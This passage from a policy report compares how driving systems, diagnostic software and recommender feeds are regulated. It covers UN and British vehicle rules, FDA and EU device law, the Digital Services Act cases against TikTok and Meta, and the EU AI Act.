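That draft's central requirement was that the system drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It left open how to measure such a driver. One way is to model a reference driver and see which crashes they could have avoided. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second when an obstacle appears ahead. If the reference driver responds after one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, stopping takes 20 + 28.6 = 48.6 metres. A driving system that hits an obstacle first visible at 55 metres has therefore failed. If the reference driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, stopping takes 58.6 metres, and the same crash is excusable. The choice of response time therefore sets the required level of safety, as the choice of braking limits does in Responsibility-Sensitive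 Safety.

The forum's experts completed a guidance document in November 2026 to help manufacturers and authorities apply both sets of rules consistently, and submitted it to the forum's session that month. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an earlier draft as adding no new obligations. A drafting proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept of a careful driver, without presuming any approach better than another. They could use a reference driver, rules of good behaviour or a combination. If they used data on real drivers, they would have to select and process it appropriately. The selection matters because crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so a system could beat the average and still be worse than a careful person.

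This flexibility lets methods improve, but two companies could meet the same requirement by different measures. The Alliance objects that the benchmark has no objective criteria and would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. That doesn't solve the problem, since unreasonable risk is at least as hard to measure as careful driving. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, also wants objective criteria, and it wants independent experts to check the safety case so that it doesn't become an "unreviewed self-attestation".

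The Alliance also criticises the draft's rule that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions" as impossible to meet, because sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. Whether a car can meet the rule depends largely on what "cause" means. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also requires a car only to avoid causing crashes, not to avoid every crash.

According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), once the cars are on the road, manufacturers must report serious events promptly, send a follow-up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. These events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. The car must also record safety-relevant data. The Alliance worries that manufacturers will have to file too many trivial reports, because the draft's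 threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. But a narrow threshold would leave out near-misses, which can reveal a fault earlier because they are much more common than serious crashes.

Experts have already planned further work, and GlobalAutoRegs lists two proposals among the papers for an October 2026 meeting. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end driving models, which make it hard to trace a decision or find the cause of a crash, and therefore hard to write a convincing safety case. Britain wants clearer categories for remote support, from giving the car information to driving it from a distance.

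Another open question is whether animals count as road users. Sentient Futures, which took part in the talks, proposed adding them to the definition. The draft's list of behaviours that a car should handle was already as detailed for animals as for pedestrians and cyclists. But some experts asked whether the change would oblige cars to respond to insects, and the decision was put off. The public may care about the answer after the pet deaths involving Waymo's cars.

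### Driving law in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before sale, and no federal standard yet covers how well a driving system drives. A company can therefore put its system into a car that meets those standards without federal permission, although some states, including California, require permits.

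Federal control comes mostly after vehicles are on the road. If a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles. NHTSA can investigate, and can order a recall if the company refuses. For a driving system, the remedy is often a software update, and Waymo has recalled its software several times.

Since 2021, a standing order has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew this reporting for three years with fewer requirements, to reduce the burden on companies. Consumer Reports wants more detail instead, such as whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether a remote worker was helping. It also wants companies to report how far their cars have driven. A fleet with 20 crashes is safer than one with 10 if it drove four times as far.

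The United States voted for the UN template, but this doesn't make it American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of a template, and to explain in writing if it cannot. One legal obstacle is that federal vehicle standards must be objective. The Alliance argues that a duty to obey traffic rules can't meet this test because states and towns write the rules, and many of the rules call for judgement. It also points out that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff to approve safety cases in advance.

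NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and other topics. The comment period runs until July 2027. The agency is also looking for rules to remove. In January 2026 it asked which vehicle standards had become "vestigial", according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to have a safety case, which would give regulators more evidence. As drafted, it would also let each manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year that are exempt from some existing standards, such as those that assume a steering wheel. The present limit is 2,500.

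The public seems to want stricter rules for autonomous vehicles. In a Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults said safety standards for these vehicles should be stricter than those for ordinary cars, and 3% said they should be less strict. People may feel differently if the extra safety made the cars more expensive or delayed their arrival, but the reported question did not cover either possibility.

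### Who answers for the driving in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must also take responsibility for how the car drives. American law leaves these questions mainly to the states.

Some cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person who can take over the driving. While the system is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. If the car signals them to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period. They remain responsible for other things throughout, such as insurance. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

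If a car runs a red light while the person in the driving seat is reading, that person would be guilty under ordinary traffic law. Under the Act, the regulator can instead fine the company, order it to fix the fault or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information. If the car injures somebody, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

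The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The first aim doesn't guarantee the second, because cars could match a careful driver on every trip and still increase the number of crashes if they led people to travel much more. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

California now holds companies partly accountable for traffic violations by their driverless cars. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Before then, they could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

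### How diagnostic software gets to market

In the United States, most diagnostic software needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. A company may need federal clearance to sell software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, but not to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. The EU requires outside approval for both driving systems and most diagnostic software. Its rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission adopted before the UN framework, already require documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users.

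The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as bandages, mostly need no review. Software that helps radiologists find breast cancer is in class II, and manufacturers usually get it cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, they can use the De Novo route, which creates a new device category. The FDA used this route in 2018 for IDx-DR, which checks eye images for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting them. Class III is for the highest-risk devices, and manufacturers normally have to prove directly that these are safe and effective.

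When new devices are judged by their equivalence to earlier ones, the standard can fall over time. Suppose each new product may detect one percentage point fewer cancers than the last and still count as equivalent. After five generations, the newest product could be five points worse than the first. The FDA can limit this drift by setting performance requirements for a whole category of devices. The careful driver is a vaguer benchmark, but it doesn't fall when a company releases a weaker product.

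The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the manufacturer's evidence. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would put more software in lower classes. The EU AI Act adds further duties.

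A 2016 US law exempts decision-support software from FDA review if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must give recommendations to health professionals rather than patients, and must let those professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation. Mammography software fails the first condition, but a program that reads a patient's record and suggests a drug may meet all four.

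The FDA used to consider software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, to be outside the exemption. Under guidance revised in January 2026, it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This is sensible for a program that identifies the only suitable antibiotic, since adding unsuitable options would help nobody. But somebody must first decide that only one option is appropriate, and doctors often disagreed about that in the dilemmas Chandak and colleagues gave them.

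The exemption also assumes that a doctor who can check the reasoning will do so. A long explanation may satisfy the condition but be useless to a doctor who has two minutes per patient.

### What doctors owe their patients

Medical device rules cover a product and its stated use, but not a doctor's decision about whether to use it for a particular patient. That decision falls under separate professional duties, which have no close equivalent in driving. A driver owes reasonable care to everyone nearby, including passengers, whereas a doctor owes particular loyalty to a patient.

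A doctor's loyalty to the patient matters when software is safe but reflects someone else's priorities. In the back-pain example from Kohane's group, a regulator could reasonably allow both the system that recommends a scan and the one that recommends waiting. The doctor still has to ask which is better for this patient, regardless of what the hospital or insurer would earn or save.

Patients also have to consent. In Britain, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, doctors have had to explain any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, along with the reasonable alternatives. It is less clear whether they must mention that software helped with the diagnosis. Many patients may not care if a radiologist reads the scan and uses the software as a second opinion. The case for telling them is stronger when the software decides which scans get a second human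 reader, as in the MASAI trial, because that affects the care they receive. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners to disclose when they use AI for diagnosis.

Telling patients that AI is being used does little for those who have no alternative. A woman told that AI will help read her mammogram can give meaningful consent only if she can ask for a human reading without losing her place in the screening programme.

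The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on AI in health in 2021 that sets out six principles: protect autonomy; promote well-being and safety; ensure transparency; ensure responsibility; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. The guidance also proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help evaluate a system during development and use. In 2024 the WHO added guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data. Neither document is binding, and the principles can conflict. A cheap screening tool could reach many more people in a poor region but be less accurate than a specialist, and the principles don't specify how much accuracy to give up for wider access.

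Doctors usually remain answerable for a diagnosis made with software, whereas British law will move responsibility for driving to a company. That is fair if the doctor can really check the software, but much less fair when the software works on its own, as IDx-DR does. The American Medical Association has argued that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for the systems' errors, which would put them in a position similar to that of Britain's self-driving companies.

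### Changes after release

AI systems can change after a regulator has examined them, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Sandhu and colleagues point out that the UN framework assumes a car will not learn on the road in ways that change its driving in real time. If cars did learn this way, each could gradually come to drive differently, and the safety case would no longer describe any of them.

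This doesn't stop the company from collecting data, training a new model at its headquarters and sending it to the whole fleet. In countries that approve vehicle types, another UN regulation requires the manufacturer to check whether an update affects the approval and, if it does, to go back to the approval authority. The Alliance worries that small changes to the operational design domain might need full recertification. In the United States, a company can generally update its driving software without federal permission, as long as the vehicle still meets the standards and the update creates no safety defect.

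The FDA can approve some future changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress explicitly authorized in 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

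For example, a company might plan to retrain its mammography software for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require a test on 5,000 images not used to develop the model, and allow release only if the model finds at least 90% of the cancers without raising more false alarms than before. The FDA's approach can also cover some automatic changes, or different versions for different hospitals, if the plan sets limits and tests for them.

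Advance approval suits diagnosis better than driving because developers can run old and new versions on the same stored images and compare the results with known diagnoses. A recorded drive is less useful because if the new version brakes earlier, the other drivers would have reacted differently, and the recording can't show how. Developers need a simulator to estimate those reactions, and its model of human behaviour may be wrong.

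But a fixed test can make a bad update look safe. If the test set contains only cancers that radiologists found at screening, a new version could pass easily while missing more interval cancers. A plan approved in advance is therefore only as good as its test cases, which the company may have chosen years before the update.

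## Which rules apply to recommenders?

Unlike most diagnostic software, a recommender needs no regulator's approval before release in the EU or the United States, so a company can change how it ranks posts for a hundred million people overnight. The EU requires large platforms to assess the risks of their own systems and publish the results. Britain imposes similar duties, mainly to protect children, and China makes companies register their algorithms. In the United States, most of the pressure on companies comes from lawsuits over past harm.

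### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. TikTok has 170 million, according to the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026). Six articles matter most for ranking:

| Article | What the platform must do | What the article leaves open |
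|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main ranking criteria and why some count more than others | The platform can keep the weights secret |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to affect them critically | The platform rates its own risks |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The law sets no limit for the residual risk |
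| 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year | The platform chooses and pays the auditor |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that works without profiling | Profiling can stay the default |
| 40 | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Researchers must apply first, project by project |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and people's mental well-being.

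The explanations under Article 27 give users only a rough idea of the ranking. In the earlier example with two posts, the order switched when a reply counted 1.5 times as much as a like. Ratios of 1.2 and 10 therefore put different posts first, but with either ratio a platform could truthfully tell users that replies count for more than likes.

Article 38 also doesn't stop a recommender from using engagement as its proxy. Profiling means using people's personal data to predict things such as their interests. A feed that shows everyone the country's most-watched videos involves no profiling, but it still selects videos by engagement.

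Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data, which may include the results of the platforms' own experiments. They have a separate right to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### What TikTok reported

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment uses the term "Concentrated Content" for runs of similar videos that break no rule but may harm people who watch them repeatedly. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company assessed these videos as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the severity of the whole category as medium-high and its probability as likely,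 which gave a medium-high risk before safeguards and a medium residual risk with them.

TikTok's single rating covers both the risk that a teenager watches hundreds of sad videos and the risk that one copies a dangerous stunt, so readers can't tell how serious the company considers either. A medical device manufacturer would have to rate each of these hazards separately.

The main safeguard is "dispersion", software meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. Isola points out that the evidence for the medium rating includes figures on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed, but dispersion applies to videos that break no rules.

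Suppose that an ordinary user sees 4 videos about sadness in every 200, while a girl who has watched several of them to the end sees 40. If all of these videos comply with TikTok's rules, the company removes none of them, so its removal figures would be the same whether dispersion worked perfectly or not at all. A useful figure would be how many similar videos people see in a row, with and without dispersion.

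### The Commission's cases

In 2026 the Commission issued four preliminary findings about these platforms' designs and protections, three against TikTok and one against Meta. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender (Computer Weekly, *European Commission*). In July it criticised TikTok's protection of minors. That month it also called on Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026).

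The November finding concerns the ranking itself. The more a person interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed recommends, and the Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rank videos by what users explicitly say they want, rather than implicit signals such as viewing time. Officials believe this is the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

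Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and concluded that TikTok's safeguards don't work. Dispersion was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't tune their feeds to pass. This is sensible, but it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

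Ranking by stated preferences would probably make many feeds more pleasant, as it did when Milli and colleagues re-ranked people's tweets. It may help less in the cases that worry the Commission most, because someone who is depressed may ask for videos about depression. A limit on repetition would address that problem more directly.

All four findings are still preliminary. According to IT-Online, a company can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A fine can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion.

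The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The word "solely" could weaken the law, because a platform that gave users' survey answers a tiny weight in the score would no longer rely solely on engagement, yet almost every post would keep its place. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) argues for binding design rules instead of small fixes. She cites Amnesty International research that found TikTok's feed can draw children who watch mental-health videos into depressive and suicidal content.

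### Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to assess the risk that their services expose people to illegal content or children to harmful content, including how their algorithms affect that risk. They must repeat the assessment before they significantly change a service's design. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

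Ofcom's codes for protecting children, which took effect in July 2025, have the most specific rules on ranking. If a recommender poses a medium or high risk, the company should keep pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. It should also give less prominence to other harmful material, such as bullying. A company can use different measures if it can explain how they meet its legal duty.

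These rules classify content mainly by type, which works well for a video that encourages self-harm. They work less well when each video is harmless on its own but seeing many of them is harmful, although Ofcom recognises that repeated exposure can cause harm. In 2022, the government dropped planned duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, after critics warned that platforms would remove too much lawful speech.

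China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They prohibit models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require providers to let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms, including a self-assessment, with the authorities within ten working days of starting the service. Companies therefore register their algorithms rather than seek approval in advance, although other rules also require security assessments.

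The Chinese rules also require providers to promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy". The DSA requires companies to reduce certain harms but doesn't tell them which values to promote. The maximum fine under the Chinese rules is 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, but the authorities can also suspend a service's updates, which would hurt a large platform much more.

### Two American defences

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue that person but not Meta. Several courts have extended this protection to recommendations, reasoning that a publisher's work includes choosing what to display. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in a 2023 case about YouTube but decided the case on other grounds.

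The other defence is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Platforms argue that ranking posts is like choosing a newspaper's front page, which an editor has a right to do. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects such choices because they give a feed "a particular expressive quality", according to an article in Lawfare. But the Court left open whether this covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the platform's own standards. A recommender that only maximises engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that reflects an editor's values.

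The two defences are hard to combine, because Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's content, while the free speech defence depends on the ranking being the company's own expression. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that ruling.

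### The trials of 2026

In the first of the Los Angeles trials, a 20-year-old woman identified as KGM argued that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), her lawyers focused on design features, such as autoplay, that they said led to longer and less intentional use. They avoided blaming particular posts. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

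The verdict may be overturned on appeal. The trial judge refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. The distinction between design and content is one weak point, because autoplay would keep few people watching if every video were dull. The *Volokh Amicus Brief* (2025), filed in another social media case, argues that platforms are expressive products, and that a claim of unfair design is really a claim about speech. But autoplay works the same way whatever the next video contains, so a company could switch it off without removing or demoting any posts. This counterargument is weaker for ranking, which always favours some posts over others.

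Claims of deception avoid the problem more neatly. In a federal case against Meta, dozens of states alleged that the company used features it knew were harmful to young people and misled the public about them, according to a court order on FindLaw. If Meta misrepresented its own research, the statement would be Meta's and not a user's, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial statements. A deception claim can get a company penalized for hiding a harmful ranking, but it wouldn't necessarily force the company to change the ranking.

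Meta tried to stop the federal cases before trial. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that in August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued. Meta therefore couldn't appeal on this point until later. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, says that about 2,400 lawsuits went ahead without a ruling on whether Section 230 covers their claims. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services of every size may now have to fight long and costly cases even if they would eventually win. Meta can afford that, but a volunteer forum might close or delete anything controversial.

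The states' trial began in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement with 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the settlement's value at up to $17.1 billion, of which Meta guaranteed $12 billion. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to limit teenagers' daily and late-night use, hide like counts by default and let teenagers switch to a chronological feed. The same month, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people there.

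The settlement changes the ranking very little. EPIC, a privacy organisation, criticises it for leaving the personalised feed as the default and for allowing Meta to keep using behavioural data to hold people's attention. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's systems and data, but the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding and the public probably won't see the reports. The DSA at least requires platforms to publish a version of their audit reports.

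About $5 billion of the total depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent duties. This condition also protects Meta commercially, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram could otherwise switch to TikTok. The same risk discourages voluntary change, because a company that makes its feed less compelling on its own loses viewing time, some of it to competitors.

Free speech disputes continue too. The Lawfare article argues that the states used the settlement to get round the Constitution, because the Ninth Circuit had provisionally blocked a California rule on like counts in 2025. Meta sued in November 2025 over California's restrictions on personalised feeds, which it says violate its First Amendment rights (Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025)). Four school districts also lost an appeal in November 2026, when a California court refused to revive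 their negligence and nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### Checks before release

If regulators had to approve rankings, they would help decide what millions of people read. China already uses that kind of power by requiring recommenders to promote mainstream values. Researchers also disagree about how much harm recommenders cause. And there is no agreed correct share of political posts to check a feed against, whereas doctors can often find out eventually whether a suspicious spot was cancer.

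These are good reasons not to let officials choose the weights, but much weaker reasons not to make a company measure the effects of a major change before releasing it to everyone. Whether teenagers sleep less after the change, or see longer runs of videos about self-harm, is a factual question, and people with very different politics can agree that both would be bad. Uncertainty about the harm is also a reason to collect evidence, and the platforms are best placed to collect it. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, so it can show a new ranking to more people in a day than most medical trials recruit in years.

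The extra cost should be modest, because large platforms already test changes on random samples of users. But these tests can be dangerous. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin describes, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't tell from his death whether the changes would have saved him, but comparing the two groups could show how well the changes worked in general. A medical trial would have needed consent, and usually a committee able to stop it if one group was doing much worse.

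The DSA already requires an assessment before a platform launches a critical new feature, so the EU could add a duty to measure outcomes without creating a system of approvals. It could limit this duty to the largest platforms and to major changes, which would spare the small services Cope is concerned about. In the United States, even a reporting duty might fail in court. The Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law in 2024 because that part made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Figures on sleep or repeated exposure involve less political judgement than a definition of hate speech, so a law that required only those figures would have a better chance.

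## Do general AI laws and standards cover all three?

The EU's AI Act is the main attempt to put all kinds of AI under one law. Its definition of an AI system includes software that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it can cover self-driving cars, cancer detectors and content feeds. But the strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and few of those duties apply directly to a car or a feed.

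| | Driving system | Diagnostic system | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the Act? | Yes, as part of a vehicle | Usually, as a medical device | No |
| Source of the main duties | Vehicle law | The AI Act and device law together | The Digital Services Act (DSA) |
| Start of the Act's high-risk duties | When the EU writes them into vehicle law | 2 August 2028 | No start, because they don't apply |

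### How a system becomes high-risk

Under *Article 6* of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first route covers AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants.

Driving systems are high-risk through the product route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of lane assistance, which can be a safety component even if a company sells it as a convenience, because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. A system that does all the driving meets this test more easily. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU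 AI Regulation Decoded.

Under the EU's AI Act, diagnostic software is high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body has to assess. The law firm Taylor Wessing estimates that this covers the vast majority of medical devices with AI, although some in class I may fall outside. Which diagnostic systems are high-risk therefore depends on device law. If the EU moved a program to class I, it would generally stop being high-risk, even if the software and its patients stayed the same.

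Recommenders don't qualify by either route. The EU has no product safety law for social networks, and Annex III doesn't include the ranking of posts. Even a recommender inside a regulated product may not qualify. The draft guidelines give the example of a music recommender in a connected toy, which is not a safety component because a poor recommendation doesn't endanger anyone.

### Why cars and medical devices have different duties

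The Act's list of product laws has two sections. The Future of Life Institute's updated copy of the list, *Annex I*, shows medical devices in Section A and motor vehicles in Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to Section A products alongside the existing product law. Only a few articles apply directly to Section B products, and most of those amend other laws.

Manufacturers of diagnostic systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Two of the detailed requirements deal directly with proxies. The technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise for, and developers must set out their assumptions about what their data measure. These rules would have made the developers of the American care-management algorithm state that they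 were using costs to measure need. The rules wouldn't have stopped them from using costs this way, but an assessor could have asked whether equally ill patients cost the same.

The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Suppose a company tests its software on 10,000 mammograms, 200 of them from Black women. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, those 200 mammograms will include about one cancer, which is too few to show whether the software misses cancer more often in Black women.

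To notice this problem, the company needs to know the women's ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive. The Act lets developers use such data to find and correct bias if other data isn't enough, but they must delete it afterwards. Since July 2026, companies with other AI systems, including recommenders, can also do this where strictly necessary, but the new provision doesn't require them to look for bias.

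For cars, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. It has no fixed deadline, so the Act doesn't yet directly require a driving company to check whether its training data are representative. One good reason to adapt the requirements first is that vehicle regulators have to work out what human oversight should mean in a driverless taxi.

The Act also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The requirement applies only to certain users of Annex III systems (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so it doesn't cover an ordinary driving system, cancer detector or content feed.

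### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties had started. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, and the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and officially published) is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

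Some products will not have to comply until well after 2028. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a cancer detector in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. It could still be selling the same version in 2035, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares companies from reassessing products already in use, but it also gives them a reason not to improve an old model.

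The Omnibus also moved machinery law, but no other product law, from Section A to Section B. Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). MedTech Europe (2026), the medical technology industry's trade association, had also wanted device law to handle the AI requirements for its products. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, which covers factory robots, by August 2028, but it still has no such deadline for cars.

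Medical device manufacturers got a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so it can limit overlapping duties. Risk management is an obvious candidate, since device law already requires it. The case for limiting the AI Act's data requirements is weaker, because device law is much less specific about training data.

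The Omnibus now lets EU countries allow tests of AI in Section B products in real conditions, if the company agrees a plan with the authorities and the country's rules ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Uuk reports that the Commission updated national officials on these testing rules for autonomous vehicles in November 2026.

### The proposed change to device law

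In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of device law, COM(2025) 1023, that would make the device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing, the AI Act would then apply only to a limited extent, and the ordinary device assessment would cover the requirements specific to AI. This would put cancer detectors in roughly the same position as cars.

The revision was still under discussion in June 2026, when MedTech Europe said it would keep arguing for this approach. Until the EU adopts the change, manufacturers have to prepare for both laws. A single assessment would save them paperwork, and patients need not lose protection if the revised device law includes the duties on data and documentation. Without those duties, a manufacturer might never have to explain what its training labels measure.

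### Could the Act reach a recommender?

In its 2023 position, the European Parliament added the recommenders of major social media platforms to the list of high-risk systems (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The entry covered only platforms designated as very large under the DSA, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), and the final Act left it out.

If the entry had survived, a platform could hardly have argued that its feed was harmless enough to be exempt, because an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The company would have had to document what the feed optimises for. Parliament's amendments to the European Commission's proposal would also have required this documentation to include an easily understandable description of the system's main goals. Regulators could then have compared those goals with the harms the platform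 reports under the DSA, but the company could still have chosen engagement as its goal.

The final Act does list as high-risk systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a feed designed to keep people scrolling isn't high-risk merely because it also shifts their political opinions, as X's feed did in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

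The Act's ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, is more relevant. It covers every AI system that meets four conditions, whether or not the system is high-risk. Suppose a feed shows a depressed woman hundreds of videos about sadness:

| Condition | Does the feed meet it? |
|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful, if it only predicts what she will watch |
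| It aims to distort her behaviour by impairing informed choice, or has that effect | Possibly, but long viewing alone doesn't prove it |
| She takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | Hard to show without comparing different feeds |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Possibly, if the videos make her illness worse |

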